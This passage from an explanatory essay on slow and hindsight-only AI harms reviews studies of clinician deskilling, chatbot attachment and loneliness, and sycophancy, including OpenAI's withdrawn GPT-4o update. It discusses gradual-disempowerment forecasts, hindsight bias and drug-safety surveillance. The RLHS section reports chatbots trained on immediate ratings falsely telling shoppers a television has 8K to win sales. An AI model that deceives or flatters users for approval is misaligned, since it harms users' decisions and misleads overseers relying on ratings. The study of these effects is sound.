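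The result for experienced doctors is reassuring but imprecise, because its confidence interval is also consistent with a real fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

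### What lost skill does to the human blocker

A temporary loss would be good news for doctors who stop using AI, but it wouldn't help a human blocker much. A blocker works only while the AI is in use, which is when doctors in the Polish study performed worse. On days without the software, those doctors had to spot danger unaided, as any blocker must when the software misses something.

The physicist who had started to think every suggestion looked right shows where this can lead. A reviewer in that state refuses good and bad plans at about the same rate, so a refusal is almost no evidence that a plan is bad. The cues may still be on the screen, but the reviewer can no longer interpret them. Training could restore the skill if someone noticed the loss. The problem is harder with new staff. Ehsan and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians sometimes trusted the program too much even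 in complex cases, and staff who never learn to plan by hand have no earlier standard to compare themselves with.

Patients may still be better off overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of doctors' skill without AI for a gain of that size. It should then either stop relying on doctors as an independent check or pay for the practice that keeps their judgement independent.

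### Attachment to chatbots

Researchers have more experimental evidence on long-term use of chatbots, partly because they can randomly assign people to different versions. The main worries are that users will come to rely on chatbots, withdraw from other people and become more convinced of mistaken beliefs.

The largest experiment deals mostly with reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

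In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and 2.7 points more reliance. At the end, their wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points stronger. Among people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth made no significant difference to that wish a month later.

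None of this made people measurably better or worse off. The warm and cold groups differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and in social health by close to zero. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended the month with slightly lower emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people assigned to talk about politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the politics group had improved and the feelings group had stayed the same, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

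Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between single replies or short exchanges, and warmth is most appealing in these early interactions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences overstate how much people will like a warm model later on. Each round of training could therefore make models slightly more companionable and better at producing attachment, even if nobody intends it.

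### Loneliness over weeks and months

Short trials have found little effect of chatbots on loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. The trial had 183 participants. If they were split evenly between two groups, it would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is several times the largest effect Kirk and colleagues found on well-being.

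Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment with 981 people. They varied whether participants used text or one of two voices, and whether conversations were personal. Neither had a significant effect. Across all groups, people became very slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others (both regression coefficients were −0.02). Because everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may choose to talk more.

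A third trial suggests that chatbots may do harm by replacing contact with other people. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 new university students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted another person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A student who chats with an AI instead of a classmate might therefore miss a chance to become less lonely, even if the chatbot does no direct damage.

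Year-long studies come closer to the timescale on which slow harms might build up, but they are observational. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated later. The second finding relied on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

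Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being, but it had an indirect one, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. The indirect link was tiny. Through it, one standard deviation more intense use at the start went with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Heavier users also spent less time with people in person. But the second survey measured current use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which of them changed first.

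Together, these studies make a large average effect on loneliness unlikely, at least over a few weeks. They are compatible with either no harm or a small harm that grows over years.

### Beliefs that one conversation leaves alone

Kirk and colleagues found that one belief changed only with repeated conversations. After a month, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher (out of 100) among people assigned to warm models than among those assigned to cold ones. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Whether the change is a harm depends on whether the belief is mistaken, but a test that stopped after one conversation would have missed it either way.

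Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, has caused more concern, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who interacted with a sycophantic system became surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts with others. The other people in those conflicts may also be harmed, even if they never use the chatbot. The paper also cites an analysis of chat logs in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The logs all came from users who had come to harm, so they cannot show how often sycophancy leads to harm.

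### Why nobody notices

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why harms that build up slowly escape attention. Their position paper presents no new data, and they say they do not assume repeated use of AI is harmful. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations this user accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider.

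Their first reason is that gradual harms are hard to notice. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and study it, but a gradual change in someone's confidence leaves nothing comparable to inspect. In the colonoscopy study, for example, the fall in detection became visible only when researchers pooled the records of 19 doctors, and until then there was no incident to report.

It is difficult to attribute these harms to a chatbot because people may already have troubles when they start using it. If a user becomes more isolated, chatbot use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Folk and Dunn found some evidence for an effect in each direction. A holdout group, chosen at random not to receive the system, would help separate these explanations.

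Measuring slow harms requires choosing which outcome to track, for how long and compared with what, which a test of single answers avoids. Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness gave different results for the same people. An average can also hide a minority who are badly affected. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimated one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, even though average well-being did not change.

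Li and colleagues call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect". They argue that testers should not declare a system safe for long use just because they found no unacceptable answer in a sample. This seems right even if long use turns out to be harmless, because the sample contains no evidence either way. They also claim that safety work focuses too little on gradual harm compared with catastrophe. That is harder to assess without knowing roughly how large the gradual harm is.

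### Forecasts for whole societies

Some philosophers and AI researchers extend this reasoning from individual users to civilization as a whole. Their arguments are forecasts, which small changes in attachment or detection rates neither confirm nor refute.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2025 that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single decisive event. In her argument, AI first causes many serious but survivable harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Societies do not fully recover from one harm before the next arrives, so they become less resilient. The harms also make each other worse, because economies, governments and public information depend on one another. Eventually a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

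The premise about recovery carries much of the weight, as a simple model shows. Suppose AI adds h units of damage each year, and society repairs a fraction r of all the damage present at the start of the year. Damage then rises until yearly repairs equal yearly harm, and levels off at

D = h / r

If a society takes on 2 new units of damage a year and repairs 25% of the total each year, damage levels off at 8. The society can continue indefinitely if collapse occurs at 10. But if the harms weaken the institutions that do the repairing and the repair rate drops to 10%, damage rises toward 20 and passes 10 within two years, even though the yearly harm is unchanged. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on harms building up faster than society can repair them or weakening its ability to repair them, and nobody has measured the rate of harm or repair for a real society.

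Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It does not require an AI that is hostile or tries to seize power, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles.
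3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the substitution, including those that would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will respond less to what people want, and a loss of influence over one institution will make it harder to control the others.
5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they will have too little influence left to do so.

Each replacement could look sensible to a person with the power to block it, as each use of the planning program did to the cancer specialists. A manager who approves an AI system for one department sees lower costs and perhaps better service. The argument is about people's collective bargaining power, which no single approval changes noticeably.

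The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Children and pensioners contribute little labour, yet many governments spend heavily on them, so institutions can serve people they do not need economically. A defender of the premise could answer that working adults vote for that spending and pay for it. If nobody's work were needed, people's protection would depend on laws and customs alone, and there is little experience of how long those last without economic power behind them.

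In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both arguments for saying too little about how societies respond to technology. In both, feedback only makes things worse. People lose their jobs, influence and trust, but hardly anyone organizes against the cause. Jedlička argues that people have historically interpreted new technologies, fought over them and sometimes refused them. Opposition to AI could slow or reverse its adoption, and different countries could take different paths. In the simple model above, this amounts to a repair rate that rises as damage becomes more obvious.

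Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, because fear of advanced AI might itself cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, which is the "social singularity" of the title. The critique is convincing as an argument that the slide would not be smooth or unopposed, but less so as an argument that it is unlikely. Jedlička lists mechanisms that could redirect the slide without estimating their strength, and uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations.

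Kulveit and colleagues' premises also suggest a reply. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protests sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. If AI can do both jobs, resistance weakens as the process advances, so both sides could be right about different periods. The outcome would depend on whether people object while their work is still needed, and the problems with salience, attribution and measurement that Li and colleagues describe would all tend to delay their objections.

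## Harms recognized only in hindsight

Even a single action can do harm that nobody recognizes until later. A reviewer who sees the whole action may still misjudge it, because its value depends on what happens next. For example, approving advice to take a job or sell a house means predicting how that decision will turn out.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score higher. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, so they have to predict what will follow from it. If an answer can make them too hopeful, the model can learn to produce false hope.

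### Foresight and hindsight feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of scoring a conversation with a chatbot. The foresight value is the benefit users expect, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the benefit that a world model predicts. A world model is a program that simulates what happens next, and this one never sees the conversation. In simplified form,

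foresight value = sum over s of b(s) × U(s, a)

hindsight value = sum over s of w(s) × U(s, a)

where s is a possible state of the world, a is what the user does after the conversation, and U(s, a) is how well that action serves the user in that state. The user's beliefs supply the probabilities b(s), and the world model supplies w(s).

Suppose a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen, and the product data for the cheapest set don't give its resolution. Buying the set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the shopper may be 95% sure that it does, so the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model estimates a 30% chance, the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The chatbot's claim changes the shopper's beliefs but not the world model's estimate, so training on foresight value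 rewards the sale, while training on hindsight value penalizes it.

### Chatbots that advise shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained to advise online shoppers, people choosing restaurants and students choosing courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy, and chose the service it preferred. In one version of the training, it chose between the services straight after the conversations, and in the other it first learned how its purchase had turned out, for example whether the television really had an 8K screen.

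The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. This was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In the shop setting, Llama-2 trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for customer satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' true utility averaged −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Training it instead on ratings given after simulated outcomes produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested the models trained in the shop setting and found that training on immediate ratings had made them more indifferent to whether what they told users was true.

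Real people reacted much as the simulated customers had. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online, gave each a shopping task, and assigned them to one of two versions of Llama-3. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The regret rate was based on whether buyers then chose to keep or return the product.

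| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Collecting more immediate ratings would not have identified the worse chatbot. At the error rates used for the screening tool, detecting a real difference of 0.05 points in those ratings would take about 6,200 people per chatbot, and the test would then favour the worse chatbot. About 25 people per chatbot would be enough to detect the difference in the later ratings.

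These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how common it is in current products, which use far larger models and many kinds of feedback. The harm was also hidden only from the customer, since an overseer with the product data could have caught the false claim about the screen before anyone bought the television. Hindsight provided information that the customer lacked, which is easier than discovering something that nobody knew.

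### What a simulated outcome leaves out

Simulated outcomes can be useful even when they are inaccurate. If the world model in the television example put the chance of an 8K screen at 45% instead of 30%, the hindsight value of buying would be −0.10, and training would still discourage the sale. Liang and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the large simulator with Llama-2 itself. Although it predicted outcomes less accurately, customers' true utility averaged 0.12, close to the 0.18 with the larger model.

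They argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, since nothing it tells the customer can change them. That is true, but the chatbot can still influence what the customer does. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying would score 0.20, and training would reward a chatbot for persuading the customer to buy. Prediction errors are therefore harmless only if they are too small to make a bad action look better than the alternatives.

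A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulated period gets longer, a rater's choices approach those of someone who sees the entire future. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before, a simulation of N steps leaves out at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the value at stake. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a 30-day simulation could miss up to 73% of that value, and a one-year simulation up to 2.5%. The proof doesn't help if the simulation would miss a consequence however long it ran.

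In one of the paper's own failures, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only a $950 machine had them, although a $770 machine did too. After the purchase, the customer learned that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The simulation didn't cover the machines the customer had not bought, so it didn't reveal the $180 loss. More generally, if two answers differ only in a consequence that the simulator doesn't represent, they get the same score. A simulator built from what most doctors believed when Vioxx was new would presumably have shown pain relief and no extra heart attacks.

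Simulated people also don't fully match real ones. In a check by Liang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B made the same choices as human participants 95% of the time, but the check covered only ten shopping scenarios with a few possible choices each. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in open-ended conversations with customer service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they adapted instead of objecting. The simulator based on GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's service by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

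*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) also found that simulated users ran into different failures from real ones. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore miss situations in which real users get angry, confused or hurt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

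OpenAI had real users' reactions to an update to GPT-4o before releasing it, but later withdrew the update because it was sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

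OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The warning signs before launch were weak. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and it later called this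 the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The testers had come closer than the measurements to identifying the problem, though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

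OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but users may be unable to judge the long-term effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral one did. Over the three weeks, however, they reported lower satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

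Without a comparison group, OpenAI could not have detected an effect this small, even from ratings given weeks later. The evidence on sycophancy is also mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision and found that AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average, even though the AI was measurably sycophantic. More sycophancy weakened this benefit. Participants in that study did not prefer a more sycophantic AI, whereas 54.6% of people in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments chose the sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since people probably want reassurance more when discussing a personal problem.

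### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

The testers' unease may not have been an obvious warning at the time, even though it looks like one now that the outcome is known. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely different outcomes were. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory an average of 38%, compared with 21% among those told no outcome.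 Across all the events, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. The shift was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of others who didn't know it.

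Once an outcome had been reported, its odds seemed about twice as high as before. A bias that large could make a correct approval look like a mistake. In the earlier blocking rule example, the reviewer was right to permit an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, because the threshold for blocking was 1 in 5,000. An investigator who doubles the odds after the harm has happened will put the action almost exactly at the threshold. The students' events were much more common than this, but the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose.

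The bias may be smaller than these figures suggest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect in 2021, but two more recent attempts failed. People can also learn from outcomes, so not every change of mind is a bias. Even so, an investigator who knows the result is a poor judge of what a reviewer should have seen.

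### Absent, uninterpretable and ignored warnings

Cases that look like hindsight-only harms can have three different causes, and each calls for a different response.

Some harms give no warning. Suppose a chatbot recommends a good restaurant, and the next day a contaminated delivery makes the restaurant's customers ill. When the chatbot gave the advice, no available information distinguished this restaurant from a safe one, so every visible feature had a likelihood ratio of 1. Only precautions that don't depend on a warning can limit such harms.

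An uninterpretable warning is one that people can see but don't yet understand. The drug's name on early Vioxx prescriptions was a warning of this kind. Better detection helps in these cases, such as tests for known types of bad behaviour and records that connect early signs with later outcomes. GPT-4o's testers felt a vague unease about the model, and a sycophancy test might have given OpenAI a score to compare with those of earlier versions.

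A warning is ignored when someone understands it but the responsible people do not act on it, as may have happened with the warnings that US regulators received about Madoff. Better detection does little in such cases. Someone who understands the danger needs the authority to stop the action and a reason to use that authority. In the blocking example, a block costs 1 and the harm costs 5,000. A company that bears the full cost of blocking but only a tenth of the loss will block only when the probability of harm reaches 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 5,000. It may therefore permit actions it knows are too dangerous for its users.

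### Sorting a case without using its outcome

An investigator can try to tell these situations apart by using evidence that doesn't reveal the outcome, like the information given to Fischhoff's students who didn't know the outcome. The investigator first specifies the harm in question and the date of the decision, then collects only records from before that date. Later recollections are less reliable. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place.

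The investigator then removes names and other clues, mixes the case with similar decisions that ended well, and gives them all to readers who don't know any of the outcomes. Each reader estimates the probability of harm and lists the evidence for it. The classification follows from what they find:

- The warning was absent if readers cannot tell the harmful case from the harmless ones, even after learning everything that researchers have since discovered about such signs in other cases.
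- It was uninterpretable if readers can pick out the case with that later knowledge but not with what people knew at the time.
- It was ignored if the records show that someone had identified the danger and told a person who could have stopped the action, and if readers with the same information also judge that the action should have been stopped.

The harmless cases are needed because they show how often similar warnings come to nothing. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls that a history of Pearl Harbor helped inspire the research by describing how people blamed the US Navy's commander for missing signals buried in noise. If testers object to every launch, their objections do little to show which launches are risky. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, too few to measure how well its testers' unease predicted trouble. Its accounts also don't include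 how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

On OpenAI's account, the warning about GPT-4o was mostly uninterpretable, but a New York Times investigation suggests that the company came closer to ignoring it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before its release. The team thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Four employees confirmed that users in the A/B test preferred the update and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

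These interviews took place after the update had failed, so hindsight bias may have affected the employees' memories, while OpenAI has an interest in the more forgivable version of events. Dated Slack messages would be better evidence than the employees' memories or OpenAI's account, and they may still become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other matters in June 2026.

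The answer may also differ from one harm to another. The team had reportedly identified flattery before launch, but it is less clear whether anyone expected the update to contribute to mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of such crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these were not limited to the few days when the update was in use. The March version that OpenAI restored had also been too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested an earlier model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. Memos from that debate would be stronger evidence than the interview, though they would concern the general danger and not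 this update.

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. This gives testers' judgement more authority, but the commercial incentives remain. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and shared a link to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

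## How drug safety finds harms that prescribers cannot see

Drug regulators often face the kind of decision OpenAI faced with GPT-4o. They must approve or reject a product on limited evidence, knowing that some effects may appear only after millions of people have used it. A doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug, but usually cannot tell which patient will suffer a rare or delayed side effect. Regulators and researchers therefore keep looking for harm after approval, mostly by counting cases across many patients.

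### What a clean trial leaves open

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. If the true risk is p, the probability of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the highest risk that would still produce a clean trial 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or

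p ≈ 3 / n

If none of the n people in a drug's trials suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of that harm at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and it works well for any n above 30. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none develops liver failure, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could develop liver failure without contradicting the trials.

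Many approvals rest on less evidence than that. Most of the pivotal trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. If a harm never appears in a trial of 1,000 people, its risk could still be as high as 1 in 333, or 30,000 cases among 10 million users. The rule also covers only the period of the trial, so a six-month trial cannot detect a harm that begins in the second year, however many people take part.

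Liver failure is rare enough that a single case attracts attention. It is harder to notice when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose 1% of older patients have a heart attack in a given year, and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A one-year trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula used for the screening tool. If 10 million of these patients took the drug, it would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year.

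### Years between approval and warning

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications as later safety events. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

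Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases the FDA judged that the drug was still worth using with more care. Some late warnings are also unavoidable if useful drugs are to be approved before every risk is known. Accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market on early evidence of benefit, and products approved this way had events at about twice the rate of others, which suggests that thin evidence matters. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. That study also counted ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

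Withdrawals take longer. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined products that companies or regulators removed from the market between 1953 and 2013. For each product, they looked up the dates of its launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
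|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The shorter times for newer products partly reflect how the review selected drugs. It could include a drug launched in 2005 only if the drug was withdrawn within about nine years, so it misses slower withdrawals of recent drugs. Reports of harm did appear sooner for newer drugs, but the time from first report to withdrawal was no shorter for drugs whose harm was reported early.

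For 71% of withdrawn products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which are doctors' descriptions of individual patients. Randomized trials or systematic reviews were available for only 7%. The share relying on case reports fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group had only 26 products.

### Counting suspicions

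Regulators use voluntary reporting systems, such as the Yellow Card scheme in Britain, to collect reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who think a drug may have caused a reaction. One report proves little, because people who take drugs also fall ill for other reasons. With thousands of reports, analysts can check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports for one drug, a comparison called disproportionality analysis.

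The simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on the Yellow Card data:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 200,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 of which mention it. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the first share divided by the second, is 4. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4 for a signal, meaning evidence of a possible link strong enough to investigate. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would likely produce. Here it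 is about 44, so the drug easily meets all three conditions.

Researchers tested the method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports, and it produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method can find real ones. Another 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. That was roughly five per drug, few enough for experts to examine one at a time.

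### Why a signal is not proof

The PRR of 4 does not mean that the new drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. The risk can't be calculated from the database, which contains only reports of suspected harm and doesn't record how many people took the drug. If every case were reported, 20 cases would be a risk of 1 in 100 among 2,000 users and 1 in 100,000 among 2 million, but the PRR would be 4 in both cases.

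The PRR also depends on the drug's other side effects. If the same drug caused a harmless rash that prompted another 1,000 reports, liver failure would make up 20 of 2,000 reports instead of 20 of 1,000, and the PRR would fall to 2, even though the number of people with liver failure had not changed. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) explain in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that neither a high ratio nor the lack of one is enough to establish whether a drug causes a reaction.

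Most adverse drug reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared voluntary reports with cases that researchers had found by searching intensively. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. Severe reactions often go unreported too. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canadian researchers identified 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years, and only 4% had been reported.

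If doctors failed to report 94% of all reactions, whatever the drug or reaction, the PRR would be unaffected because every count would shrink by the same proportion. But reporting is uneven. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that under-reporting may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions, and that its extent is still unknown. The 20 reports of liver failure might represent about 130 cases if doctors report 15% of them, or about 330 if they report 6%.

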